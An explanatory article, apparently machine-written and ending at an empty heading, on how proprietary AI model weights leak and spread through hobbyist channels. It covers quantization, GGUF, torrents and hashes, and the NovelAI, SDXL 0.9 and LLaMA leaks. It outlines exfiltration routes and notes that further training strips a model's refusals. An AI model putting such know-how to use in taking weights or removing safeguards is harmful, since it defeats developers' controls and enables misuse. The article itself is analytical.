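# Leaks of Proprietary Model Weights Through Hobbyist Channels

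## Model weights and how hobbyists share them

A weight leak occurs when someone publishes an AI model's learned parameters without the developer's permission. Since 2022, several models that companies meant to sell as a service or share only with selected researchers have leaked. Hobbyists, the amateurs and independent programmers who run AI models on their own computers, did most of the copying, testing and altering that followed. The best-known cases are Meta's LLaMA language models, which appeared as a torrent in March 2023, and "Miqu", a compressed copy of a prototype by the French company Mistral, which an anonymous user posted in January 2024. In November 2026, a supposed Anthropic checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training) appeared on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and people disputed whether it was genuine.

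Most models that hobbyists run were not leaked. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights under a licence it chose, while in a gated release it approves each recipient before download. Leaked models spread easily in large part because they travel through the same tools and forums as these authorised ones.

### Why the file is enough

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes those lists through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers called weights. The model then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets the weights, using trillions of tokens for large models, and they stay fixed afterward. On disk, a model with 70 billion parameters is 70 billion numbers and a few small files describing how they fit together. Anyone who has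 those numbers and the model's design can do the same calculations without contacting the developer.

The research organisation RAND calls the weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, a podcast interview with a RAND security researcher, Nevo cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra. Running a finished language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens. Somebody who takes the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. Nevo adds that the taker needs some skill in machine learning and may need to know the exact architecture, which the weights do not always reveal, but dismisses both as "fairly small potatoes". The taker also escapes most of the developer's safeguards, because the developer cannot monitor use on a private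 machine and further training can remove the refusals it trained in.

A developer cannot revoke leaked weights the way it can change a leaked password, because anyone with the file can run the model without the developer's servers. Hosting sites can delete their copies, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) this puts a significant barrier in front of casual misusers, but it does not affect copies on private disks or other hosts. The developer also cannot repair those copies remotely. If it later finds a flaw in the model, it can fix its own service, but people running the leaked copy keep the flaw unless they choose to replace the file.

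### Quantization

Size used to be the practical obstacle to running large models on hobbyist hardware. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 GB at 16 bits per weight, a common format for finished models, but a high-end gaming graphics card has only 24 or 32 GB of memory. Quantization shrinks the file by storing each weight with fewer bits.

Four bits can represent sixteen values, say the whole numbers from −8 to 7. To squeeze ordinary weights into that range, the program picks a scale that a group of weights will share, divides each weight by it, and rounds. Take six weights of which the largest is 0.70. Dividing 0.70 by 7 gives a scale of 0.1, and the rest follows:

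| Original weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored integer | Restored weight | Error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.58 | −5.8 | −6 | −0.60 | −0.02 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.26 | 2.6 | 3 | 0.30 | +0.04 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| −0.04 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.04 |

The error here cannot exceed half the scale, or 0.05. That is small next to 0.70 but enough to turn the last weight into zero. The loss is also permanent. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 3, and nothing in the file distinguishes them. Dequantization, which converts the integers back to a higher-precision format, makes the file bigger but turns both weights into 0.30.

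One large weight makes the rounding of its neighbours less accurate. If the 0.70 had been 2.10, the scale would have had to be 0.3, and 0.12 would have rounded to zero too. Practical formats therefore share each scale among only a few weights. Q4_0, an early 4-bit format, uses blocks of 32, according to the documentation on Mintlify. Storing the scales takes extra space. Crucible's *GGML Types* lists 9,437,184 bytes for a table of 16,777,216 weights in this format, or 4.5 bits per weight. According to ApXML, heavy compression often badly degrades the layers that relate each token to earlier ones, while the large layers between them tolerate it. Newer formats such as Q4_K_M therefore mix bit depths within one file.

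The guide to llama.cpp's *quantize* tool lists perplexity and Kullback–Leibler divergence as the usual measures of how much quality a model loses in quantization. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a sample of real text, and Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far its next-token probabilities have drifted from those of the original. The guide also warns that quantizing a file a second time can severely reduce quality compared with starting from 16 or 32 bits. If a leaker posts only a quantized copy, anyone who wants another size has to make it from weights that have already lost precision.

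### GGUF and llama.cpp

The program llama.cpp, which the developer Georgi Gerganov published in March 2023, made it common for hobbyists to run language models on their own computers. It runs models on a computer's main processor, without a graphics card. Later versions can also use a graphics card, and can split a model between the card's memory and the computer's main memory when the model is too big for the card alone.

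In August 2023 the project introduced GGUF, its file format. An ordinary release is a folder that holds the weights in several pieces, with separate files for the configuration and the tokenizer (the part that cuts text into tokens). GGUF puts everything into one file. Under the ggml project's specification, that file is meant to contain all the information needed to load the model, and it must name the architecture. So Nevo's caveat about architecture applies to the first person who packages a leaked model and to hardly anyone after that, provided llama.cpp already supports the design. The format also has plain-text fields for the author, the organisation and the person who did the quantizing, but they are not evidence of origin, because whoever makes the file can type "Mistral" or anything else into them.

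Compressed with Q4_K_M, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model takes up 43.1 GB, according to llama.cpp's figures. ApXML notes that such a model fits in the memory of a 64 GB Apple M2 Max. The conversation also takes up memory, which SitePoint puts at 1.25 to 2 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model with 4,096 tokens of context and 8 to 10 GB with 32,000. Two 24 GB graphics cards have just enough memory for short exchanges. The compressed model is often faster too, because the machine has less data to read for each token. In llama.cpp's tests, an 8-billion-parameter model generated 29 tokens per second at 16 bits and 72 at Q4_K_M. A 405-billion-parameter model still takes up 249 GB at the same setting, which few home computers can hold.

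Compression also makes it harder for the developer to get a leaked model taken down. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, pointed out in its report on open models that size affects how well takedown requests work, because large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A model compressed enough to run on a personal computer no longer depends on a company that might comply with such a request.

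### The channels

A file can be online without anyone finding it. In a comment that NTIA quotes, GitHub says that "the default state is obscurity" even for public material. Hobbyists use different channels for finding, checking, storing and preserving files.

On 4chan's technology board, /g/, people post without an account, and new threads push out old ones. This suits someone who would lose a job or face a lawsuit over an upload, but it leaves readers with no track record by which to judge the poster. The board cannot hold a file of many gigabytes, so posters link to a file hosted elsewhere and say what it contains.

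r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run language models at home, is where a claim like that meets a larger and more technical audience. Accounts have histories, votes lift useful tests to the top, and the threads remain searchable for years. Discord, a chat service, is quicker and more private. Groups that build modified models keep servers there, and a dozen people can compare results within minutes of a download finishing. Search engines do not index those conversations, so outsiders trying to reconstruct a leak later will often miss its first hours.

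Hugging Face stores the model files. It gives each model a page with a description and fast downloads, and most hobbyist software can fetch files from it directly. The team behind llama.cpp joined the company in February 2026. Its weakness for leakers is that one company runs it and can delete a page.

Torrents avoid that weakness. A torrent client splits the file into pieces, and everyone who downloads pieces also uploads them to others, so no single server holds the only copy. Joining requires only a magnet link, a line of text containing an identifier computed from the torrent's description. The client uses the identifier to find other participants, gets the description from them, and then starts downloading the file. A magnet link fits in a forum post, and deleting the post does not delete the copies. A torrent stops working only when nobody with a complete set of pieces remains online,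 which often happens once people lose interest in a file. A torrent is not necessarily a leak. Mistral deliberately released its Mixtral 8x7B model by torrent in December 2023.

### One file's progress

If someone posts a magnet link on /g/ and claims it leads to a company's unreleased 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, the first to download it will be people with a fast connection and 140 GB to spare. They load the model, ask it questions, and report on r/LocalLLaMA whether it is any good and whether it answers like the company's hosted service. Cautious users open it on an isolated machine, since some model formats can carry hostile code.

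If a model works, somebody converts it with a llama.cpp script, which turns the folder into a 16-bit GGUF file. The quantizing tool then makes smaller versions. In kaitchup's tutorial, *llama.cpp GGUF quantization*, the user lists quantization methods and the program produces one file for each. Established volunteers do this for nearly every major release. *Choosing a GGUF Model* counts 25 GGUF versions of Qwen3 8B from one such group, Unsloth. A leaked model can go through the same process, which lets people with a good desktop run it, as well as those who own or rent servers.

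Hobbyists also share derivatives of existing models. A fine-tune is made by training an existing model further, perhaps on fiction, or on examples that teach it not to refuse requests. This takes far less computing power than training from scratch. A merge takes even less, because it involves no training. The maker averages the weights of two related models, or interleaves their layers to build a model with more layers, and then tests whether the result is any better. Even a leak that exists only as a quantized file can be used to make derivatives. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* shows how to load a GGUF file into its standard library, change the model, and convert it back. Removing safeguards is a popular use of these methods. According to CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe*, Hugging Face already holds thousands of open-weight variants whose makers deliberately removed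 the guardrails.

People keep track of copies with hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 computes a short fingerprint from a whole file. Changing a single bit gives a completely different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same one. If a file on Hugging Face and one from a torrent have the same hash, they can be treated as identical. The torrent client also checks the hash of every piece it receives.

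A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made the original. If someone filled a file with random numbers and named it after a famous model, every exact copy would still have the same hash. A hash can be tied to a company only if the company published the hash or signed the file, and it has normally done neither for an unreleased model. Different hashes are also weak evidence that two models are unrelated, because converting a model to GGUF or quantizing it changes the hash. Even correcting a typo in the author field does, though it leaves every weight unchanged. Hobbyists who want to know where a model came from need a provenance test, which compares the weights or behaviour of two models to see whether one derives from the other.

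### Four ways out

Security researchers worry most about intrusion. In a typical attack, as Nevo describes it, the attacker gets an employee to open a message or a website, runs code on that employee's computer, moves from there to the company's servers, and sends the weights out. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This seems to conflict with the case of NovelAI, an image-generation company that disclosed a break-in in October 2022 as its models began to circulate, unless the statement covers only the leading general-purpose models. An employee who steals the weights is a borderline case of intrusion. RAND groups such insiders with cybercrime syndicates because many of the same defences work against both, according to 80,000 Hours' interview.

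In the second route, the developer gives the weights to a researcher or customer, and someone on the receiving end passes them on. Nevo puts both the LLaMA and Miqu leaks in this category and does not consider either a serious security failure, because neither company was guarding the files closely. Meta, in Nevo's words, gave LLaMA to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely". That judgement seems fair, and it means the two leaks are weak evidence about how well a company could protect weights that it did keep to itself.

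Weights also leak by mistake. An employee makes a repository public a day early or uploads the wrong folder, and strangers have copies by the time the company notices. The authenticity of these copies is seldom in doubt if someone recorded that the file was on the developer's own account.

Finally, an app that runs a model offline must store the weights on the user's device. The developer can encrypt them, but the app must decrypt them to run the model, and a user with full control of the device can often copy them then. Other owners of the same version can check the copy by repeating the extraction and comparing hashes. An anonymous upload from an approved recipient comes with no developer account or app to check it against, so hobbyists have to judge it by the weights themselves and how the model behaves.

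## NovelAI and SDXL 0.9: the image-model leaks of 2022 and 2023

The American company Anlatan added an image generator to NovelAI, its subscription service for writing fiction with AI, on 3 October 2022. The generator was a version of Stable Diffusion, the image model that Stability AI had released openly that August, which Anlatan's engineers had trained further on anime-style pictures. A subscription cost $10 to $25 a month, according to *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023), an economics study that uses the leak to examine the market for anime art. On 6 October, in the study's account, hackers attacked NovelAI's server and published the model with its training code. Anyone could then download the files by torrent and make the same kind of image at home, in seconds and for free.

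### The break-in at NovelAI

How the intruders got in is less certain. About a week after the leak, Analytics India Magazine attributed it to a 4chan user and an exploit on GitHub, a code-hosting site, but did not explain the exploit. This account and the economics study's, which refers to a "server", may describe the same event, since a copyright complaint that Anlatan (2022) later sent to GitHub mentions a repository that outsiders had no permission to open. The study's wording should not carry much weight, because it also dates the release of Stable Diffusion to March 2022, more than five months too early.

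The complaint is the best evidence of what the intruders took, because Anlatan wrote it and swore to its accuracy under penalty of perjury. It refers to "our model and development code" and to a back-end system called hydra. *NovelAI Tutorial*, a setup guide that hobbyists wrote within a week of the leak, distinguishes two parts of the leaked material. The intruders may also have taken text models, since NovelAI's original business was fiction, but the complaint, the study and the magazine mention only the image model and code.

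Much of the day-by-day record comes from *新闻* ("News"), a page on novelai.dev, a hobbyist site not run by NovelAI. The page is a Chinese version of an English summary and relies heavily on forum posts. On 19 October it noted that links to models were going dead and asked readers with spare capacity to provide backups. On 23 October it passed on a user's report that a Chinese service, apparently Baidu, was blocking NovelAI's model.

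Anlatan sent Google two takedown notices on 12 November, five weeks after the files began circulating. The notices concerned notebooks on Colab, Google's service for running code in a browser, that people were using to distribute the leaked checkpoints. Hugging Face's *takedown-notices* (2022) includes one from NovelAI dated 22 November, and on 30 November GitHub published Anlatan's complaint about a repository that linked to the leaked files and contained a copy of hydra. Anlatan had caught the same user once before. It had to list every fork (a copy of the repository under another account) separately, and it found 23. Sixteen still had "NovelAI" in their names, although the original's name by then had "ImageAI" instead, which suggests that the owner had renamed it after most of the copying.

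The model stayed online despite all this. In June 2024, Hugging Face was still hosting deepghs' *animefull latest*, a converted copy whose page described it as the leaked NovelAI model.

### Getting the files to work

Most people who tried the leaked model used stable-diffusion-webui, a free program by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111. It runs the model on the user's own graphics card and puts the controls in a browser window. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder called CLIP turns the prompt into lists of numbers. The main network starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step, guided by those numbers. A third component, the VAE (variational autoencoder), converts the result into pixels.

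The leaked folder held a checkpoint, a VAE and several hypernetworks, which are small extra networks that shift the main network's style by altering how it responds to a prompt. *NovelAI Tutorial* explained which of the program's folders each file belonged in and told users to name the VAE after the checkpoint. Users at first had to patch the program by hand, but an update soon made that unnecessary, and the guide then told them not to edit any files.

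The pictures still differed from those on the paid site unless users copied NovelAI's other changes, one of which NovelAI described in a technical post that October. Stable Diffusion normally guides the image with the output of CLIP's last layer, but NovelAI used the layer before it, as Google's Imagen model had done, partly because the values seemed to change abruptly in the last layer. The web interface gained a setting for this. *关于 AUTOMATIC1111/stable-diffusion-webui 的 FAQ*, a Chinese guide to the program, gives 2 as the right value for NovelAI's model and calls the setting a hack that doesn't suit any other model. According to novelai.dev, a new version on 11 October added an option to shift the random seed, and one value brought the results close to NovelAI's own.

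Hobbyists could also use this matching to check that the leak was real. Two copies of an image model produce almost the same picture when they start from the same noise with the same settings, so a subscriber could compare an image from the leaked copy with one from the service. A close match on many prompts would be hard to explain unless both were running the same weights.

Hardware was less of a problem than it is with large language models. On 10 October novelai.dev reported that the web interface ran quickly on a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. By 9 November hobbyists had also worked out what two of the paid site's buttons did. "Variation" fed a picture back into the model at a fixed strength of 0.8 and added 1 to the seed for each new image. "Enhance" enlarged the picture by up to half and ran it through the model again. With the leaked weights and these findings, people could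 reproduce a good part of the product as well as the model.

### The accusation against AUTOMATIC1111

After the leak, AUTOMATIC1111 added support for hypernetworks to the web interface, which let it use the leaked ones. NovelAI's team accused the developer of using its proprietary code. According to novelai.dev's summary, AUTOMATIC1111 replied that the feature was based on older, openly published research, that the disputed function had been public since 21 December 2021, and that NovelAI was the one that had used code from the web interface. Moderators of the Stable Diffusion Discord server asked for the feature to be removed because a core NovelAI developer thought the code must be connected to the leaked source. AUTOMATIC1111 refused and was banned from the server. This account relies on posts on Reddit, Discord and 4chan.

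Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, gave his side in a public question session that October. In imaginAIry's *Q&A with Emad Mostaque*, a lightly edited transcript, he takes personal responsibility for approving the ban and cites a "very strict no-support policy for stolen code". He adds that some of the messages behind the decision were never public, so outsiders cannot judge it. He also says that Stability AI had no commercial partnership with NovelAI, whereas Analytics India Magazine describes the two companies as linked. He says NovelAI was about to open-source its improvements, he believed within a week, when someone stole the code.

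The magazine gives insufficient reasons for calling the allegations unfounded: that AUTOMATIC1111's code was open source and that it came out before NovelAI's. Mostaque said the web interface was not open source, and users were still asking about its licence in November, so "open" here can only mean that anyone could read the code. An earlier publication date for one function also doesn't clear everything the developer added later.

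If the two programs did share a passage, AUTOMATIC1111 might have copied it from the leak, NovelAI might have copied it from the web interface, or both might have taken it from the 2021 code. Determining which happened would require a line-by-line comparison of the leaked source with the dated public versions. Neither the magazine nor novelai.dev provides one, so the charge of copying is unproven. The evidence that AUTOMATIC1111 made the web interface compatible with the leaked files is much stronger, but a programmer can do that without copying stolen code.

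According to Analytics India Magazine, Stability AI then took over the r/StableDiffusion forum on Reddit, removed most of the moderators, and took down the link to the web interface. David Ha, the company's new head of strategy, soon promised to give the forum back. Stability AI did not try to get the program removed from GitHub, and novelai.dev was advising readers to download the program's updates daily.

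### Leaked weights in other people's models

Hobbyists also merged NovelAI's weights into other anime models. Models that started as Stable Diffusion have the same layout, so every weight in one has a counterpart in the other:

merged weight = (1 − α) × weight from A + α × weight from B

The maker of a merge chooses α, the share that comes from model B. If α is 0.5, weights of 0.40 and 0.20 give 0.30, but so do 0.50 and 0.10. The finished file contains only the 0.30, so a user cannot work out the parent models from it and learns their names only if the maker wrote them down. Each parent's share also shrinks with further merging. If a model that is half NovelAI is blended evenly with one that contains no NovelAI weights, the result is a quarter NovelAI, and another such blend reduces that to an eighth. A provenance test might confirm a suspected parent, but an ordinary user would not run one.

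A model's abilities can survive when its weights are averaged with another model's. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes merging a Stable Diffusion 1.5 model trained on the anime series Naruto with one trained on paintings from WikiArt. The merged model could draw Naruto characters, but the WikiArt model could already reproduce such a character before the merge, so this is a less clear case of leakage than the paper claims. The researchers then altered the Naruto model's weights so that it still worked alone but produced incoherent pictures once merged, a protection that a developer would have to apply before the model leaked.

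The best-known model suspected of containing NovelAI's leaked weights is Anything V3, a popular anime model. A reposted copy of its page, *Anything V3*, describes the style and how to run the model but names no parent models. In the notes for a rival model, *ACertainThing* (nomadoor), the rival's maker dismisses Anything V3 as models thrown together at random. If that is right, Anything V3 is a merge, but not necessarily one that includes NovelAI's model.

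A more direct claim appears in a Hugging Face thread, *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, whose title alleges copyright infringement. The poster wrote that the publisher of Anything V3 had confessed, and pasted Anlatan's two notices to Google as proof. Others called the post spam, and one replied that NovelAI had itself taken artists' work for training. The notices seem to be real, but they concern Colab notebooks that distributed NovelAI's own checkpoints and do not mention Anything V3. Hobbyists commonly assumed that the model contained NovelAI's weights, and they may well have been right, but the evidence here is hearsay.

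The link to the leaked weights is harder to trace in later versions. *Anything V5 (MNN)*, a repackaged copy of a successor, has an open licence that permits commercial use. Its packager took that licence from another repackager's page and warns users that the origin is unconfirmed. If the model were derived from leaked weights, the licence would not make them legitimate. *OrangeMixs*, a collection of merges popular in Japan, also has an open licence. Its page header lists a licence and a dataset but no parent models, so any link to NovelAI has to be established from the recipes that the maker chose to publish.

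Some makers did not know whether their models contained the leaked weights. In *Was the leaked NAI model, or a merge containing it, the base*, a user who hoped to avoid the leaked weights asked a model's author whether they were in it. The author replied that they were not the base but could have come in through a merge: "I forgot which models I merged it with." The author promised to use only models from outside the leak next time. In *Models used in merge*, another user asked whether a model contained Anything V3, this time because of the colour problems it caused. The only evidence that it did not is the reply, a plain "No".

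Deepghs' converted copy is the strongest case, because its uploader had no obvious reason to make up a label that could get the file taken down. But the label is still only the uploader's claim, and the conversion changed the file's hash, so it can't be matched to the original's.

### SDXL 0.9

Stability AI's leak the following summer was much smaller. SDXL was a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and the company had run a public beta since April 2023. In June it announced version 0.9. The Decoder reported that the model was already available on Clipdrop, Stability AI's own site, with access for other paying users due on 26 June. Researchers could also apply for the weights, and Stability AI asked them to log in to Hugging Face with an academic email address. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* limited use of the weights to non-commercial research. The company planned to release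 version 1.0 openly in mid-July.

Aituts' newsletter *Stable Diffusion XL LEAK + Midjourney V6 coming NEXT month* reported that the SDXL 0.9 weights were "spreading like wildfire" before an official release set for 18 July. It attributed a comment in the Reddit thread about the leak to Joe Penna of Stability AI, so the company's staff evidently knew about the leak quickly. Neither the newsletter nor Hugging Face's public exchanges identify the leaker. The most likely source is an approved researcher, because Stability AI had just started giving approved researchers the files, but an employee could also have leaked them.

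Stability AI's weights had leaked before. In the same question session in 2022, Mostaque complained that someone had leaked them after the company released them to academics. AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*, which is based on a single report, states that Stable Diffusion reportedly leaked on 4chan before its public release in August 2022. The company used much the same release method the next year, perhaps because it meant to publish the weights within weeks anyway.

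Stability AI did ask Hugging Face to remove copies of SDXL 0.9. In *Legal issue(s)* (multimodalart), a Hugging Face staff member tells a user that the site will make a repository private at Stability AI's request until the leaked model is removed. The repository also held other models, so the user deleted only the SDXL folder. The takedown was easy because it involved one host and the user cooperated.

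Version 1.0 came out on 26 July, eight days after the date given in the newsletter. *Stability AI releases Stable Diffusion XL, its next-gen image synthesis model* (2023) notes that anyone with suitable hardware could download the model and run it for free. After that, there was little reason to want the leaked version, which was older and had a stricter licence. There is no sign that the leak caused the short delay, but it did give hobbyists a few weeks' head start on tools and fine-tunes.

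NovelAI itself chose SDXL as the basis for its third image model, as Ossa, Doğan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3*. The model came out on 15 November 2023, according to the hobbyist FAQ *NovelAI Diffusion V3*, and produced images at a higher resolution than the leaked one. The leaked weights stayed as they were in October 2022, so the company could recover part of its advantage by building a better model. NovelAI later gave away the weights of its second model too, for research and personal use, according to a reposted copy of its own page.

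### Theft and redistribution

The intruders at NovelAI took whatever they could reach, including code and infrastructure that customers would never have received. Someone who redistributes a research release can pass on only what the developer included. For SDXL, that meant the weights, and Stability AI was making the code to run them public anyway. A research release also gives the developer more information about who might have leaked it. Stability AI had a list of accounts that had accepted its licence, while Anlatan, as far as its complaint to GitHub shows, was pursuing people who had copied the files and not the person who stole them.

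The difference in harm came from what each company lost, not from how the files got out. NovelAI lost the model behind a paid service three days after launch, while Stability AI lost a few weeks of control over a model it was about to give away. If an approved tester had leaked NovelAI's checkpoint, subscribers would have had the same free alternative. If someone had broken into Stability AI that July and taken only SDXL 0.9, the theft would have mattered about as little as the leak did.

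## LLaMA: the torrent of March 2023

Four months before SDXL 0.9 leaked, Meta lost control of a language model that it had also shared for research. It announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters. Unlike Stability AI, it had not promised to open the weights to everyone a few weeks later. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), Meta offered them under a noncommercial research licence and said it would consider applicants from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories case by case. It justified sharing the weights by arguing that few researchers had the resources to train or run large models, which held back work on bias, toxic output and misinformation.

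Applicants filled in a Google form. According to the instructions in Meta's code repository, *LLaMA*, each successful applicant got an email with a signed URL, a web address containing a code that the server checks before sending the files. The applicant pasted the URL into a short script, which downloaded the weights.

### From 4chan to Meta's own repository

On 3 March someone calling themselves "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan's technology board, in a thread for people who role-play with chatbots. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to Thursday evening, Indian time, which would be 2 March. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* dates it to Friday, 3 March, as do most later accounts.

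The same day, someone opened a pull request (a proposal to change a project's files) to add the magnet link to the official instructions in Meta's LLaMA repository, under the title "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently". It was a joke about the application form, but it also let anyone looking for the official code find the link. On 4 March another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face.

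The four models together took up 235 GB. Meta stored each weight in two bytes, so a folder's size shows roughly how many weights it holds. The folder labelled 30B was 65.1 GB, or about 32.5 billion weights, which explains why Meta called the same model 33B in its announcement.

At first the smallest model needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory, according to Analytics India Magazine, but over the weekend people quantized it to run on an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card. A week after the torrent, llama.cpp let people run LLaMA without a graphics card. The programmer Simon Willison got the 13-billion-parameter model working on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

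### Shawn Presser's shortcut

Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn (2023), explained his part in the leak in a written interview with The Verge on 6 March and published the full text himself. He had started downloading the torrent, found that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. One was the leaker's copy of Meta's download script, which still contained the leaker's signed URL. The URL delivered the weights straight from Meta's servers at up to 220 MB per second, about twenty times the torrent's speed. Presser put a script that used the URL on GitHub and announced it on Twitter.

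Meta shut off the link within two hours. In an early version of his notes to the script in *llama-dl*, shawwn recorded the closure at 2:43 a.m. US Central time. By 3:58 a.m. he had copied all the files to Cloudflare's storage service, R2, and pointed the script there. He chose R2 because it charges nothing for outgoing data. At 5 cents per gigabyte, a thousand full downloads would have cost him almost $12,000. By the time of the interview, more than 140,000 people had viewed his announcement, and he assumed that thousands had downloaded the model.

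The link also provided proof that the leak was real, of a kind hobbyists can rarely get. Presser pointed a torrent program at the files he had fetched from Meta, and it began sharing them immediately. This meant the hashes matched, so the files from 4chan were identical to the ones on Meta's server.

Many early users thought LLaMA was poor. Presser blamed the default settings in Meta's sample code, which control how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. One of them, temperature, divides the model's scores before the program turns them into probabilities, so a higher value gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. Meta used 0.8, and Presser preferred 0.7. If there are only two candidates, with scores 2 points apart, the program picks the weaker one 7.6% of the time at 0.8 and 5.4% of the time at 0.7. Presser also limited the choice to a fixed number of the most probable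 tokens and penalized tokens that had already appeared, because the model otherwise kept repeating itself.

He reported no separate measurements of these changes, so his claim that 0.7 was "perfect" and made a huge difference is doubtful. The repetition penalty probably did more. People were also prompting LLaMA as if it were ChatGPT, but Meta had trained it only to continue text, so "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" worked better than a question. When a leak's origin is uncertain, mistakes like these could lead people to dismiss a genuine model as a fake.

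### What the takedown notices removed

On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face complied. One request concerned a Space, a small app that runs on the site. In a public notice on the Space, Hugging Face's staff said Meta had described it as an unauthorised distribution, and asked Meta and the owner to discuss it openly. They also linked to a discussion on the repository ricecake/LLaMA, but a later commenter found that the link no longer worked, presumably because the repository was gone.

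VICE's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quotes almost the same wording and attributes it to GitHub. But Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, posted it, so VICE probably confused the two sites. Delangue also warned users not to upload the weights.

Two weeks later, on 20 March, the contractor OpSec Online sent GitHub a copyright notice on behalf of Meta (2023) against Presser's repository. Unlike Anlatan, OpSec did not have to list every fork. It stated that all or most of the forks infringed in the same way, and because the network had more than 100 repositories, GitHub disabled all 403 of them.

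Presser's repository held a page of notes and a script, but no weights. The weights were in the torrent and on Cloudflare's servers, which the notice did not mention. Meta had made the fast download harder to find, but anyone with the magnet link could still get the same files.

According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which summarised a Business Insider report in early 2024, the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not protect the material, and GitHub restored it. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site waits 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice and then restores the material unless the copyright owner sues. Meta apparently took no further legal action, so no court ruled on whether it could claim copyright in the weights.

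Hobbyists prepared for more takedowns. By early April they were sharing another torrent, with the weights converted for Hugging Face's software. On the page of a model derived from LLaMA, a user named edmundronald asked for a backup of that model too, in the thread *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?* When someone asked why, another user suggested it would protect against a notice from Meta. A torrent already existed, and a reply directed people to the Discord server of LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, a well-known LLaMA fine-tune.

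### One leaker among many recipients

Meta's approval process had to succeed with every recipient, since a single leak was enough to defeat it. If each of n recipients independently has a probability p of passing on the files, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It rises quickly with n, even when nearly everyone is trustworthy:

| Recipients | Chance of a leak if 1 in 10,000 would leak | Chance of a leak if 1 in 1,000 would leak |
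|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

Better vetting lowers p, but a university affiliation is weak evidence about whether someone will share a file, and checking it doesn't protect against a stolen email account or a false application. Meta later reported more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, but that total covers several months, and Meta has not published how many people it had approved by 3 March. The calculation also ignores deterrence. Recipients who expect the company to catch them are less likely to leak, so their decisions are not independent.

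The signed URL gave Meta a way to catch this leaker. Presser expected the company to check its issued links until it found the one in the torrent, and he thought it would lead to an approved researcher, not an employee. Presser, who had the files, found the leaker's identifier in the script, although Analytics India Magazine describes it as part of the leaked model. Signed URLs are usually meant to keep out people without permission, whereas the magazine describes the identifier as a device for tracing leaks. A more careful leaker could have deleted the script and left Meta with nothing to trace, because nothing suggests that Meta had marked each recipient's weights differently. Even with the URL, Meta could identify only the account that had received the link, not the person who used it. The company has not publicly named anyone.

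Meta did not deny the leak in its statement to VICE. A spokesperson wrote that LLaMA was for research, that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. The word "tried" understated what had happened, since the weights were already on 4chan. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research practices. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that the outcome was the worst of both worlds, because ordinary people still had little access to the model while any malicious actor who looked for it could get it.

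### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the "leak", a word they put in quotation marks. They argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections the release had, and that the company appeared to have made no meaningful risk assessment beforehand.

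The letter contained nine questions, with answers due by 15 June. The senators wanted to know how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to prevent redistribution, and whether it had tracked fraud and spam made with LLaMA. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers without giving them the weights.

Those are good questions, but the letter's evidence of harm was thin. It cited people using LLaMA to write Tinder profiles and automate conversations there, and Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers had built from LLaMA and whose public demo they soon closed over incorrect and troubling answers. Neither example involves fraud or cybercrime. The senators also complained that LLaMA would write a letter in which someone pretends to be a person's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT refused. That comparison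 describes the risk fairly, but ChatGPT was a finished product trained to refuse some requests, while LLaMA was the kind of raw model from which companies make such products.

Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but told employees that week that Meta remained committed to an open, science-based approach to AI research. Meta does not appear to have published a written answer to the letter's nine questions. Some experts VentureBeat interviewed saw the letter itself as pressure. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market policy group, called it the "politics of intimidation" and feared that lawmakers would next pressure companies that host open models.

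### Spam, phishing and hate speech

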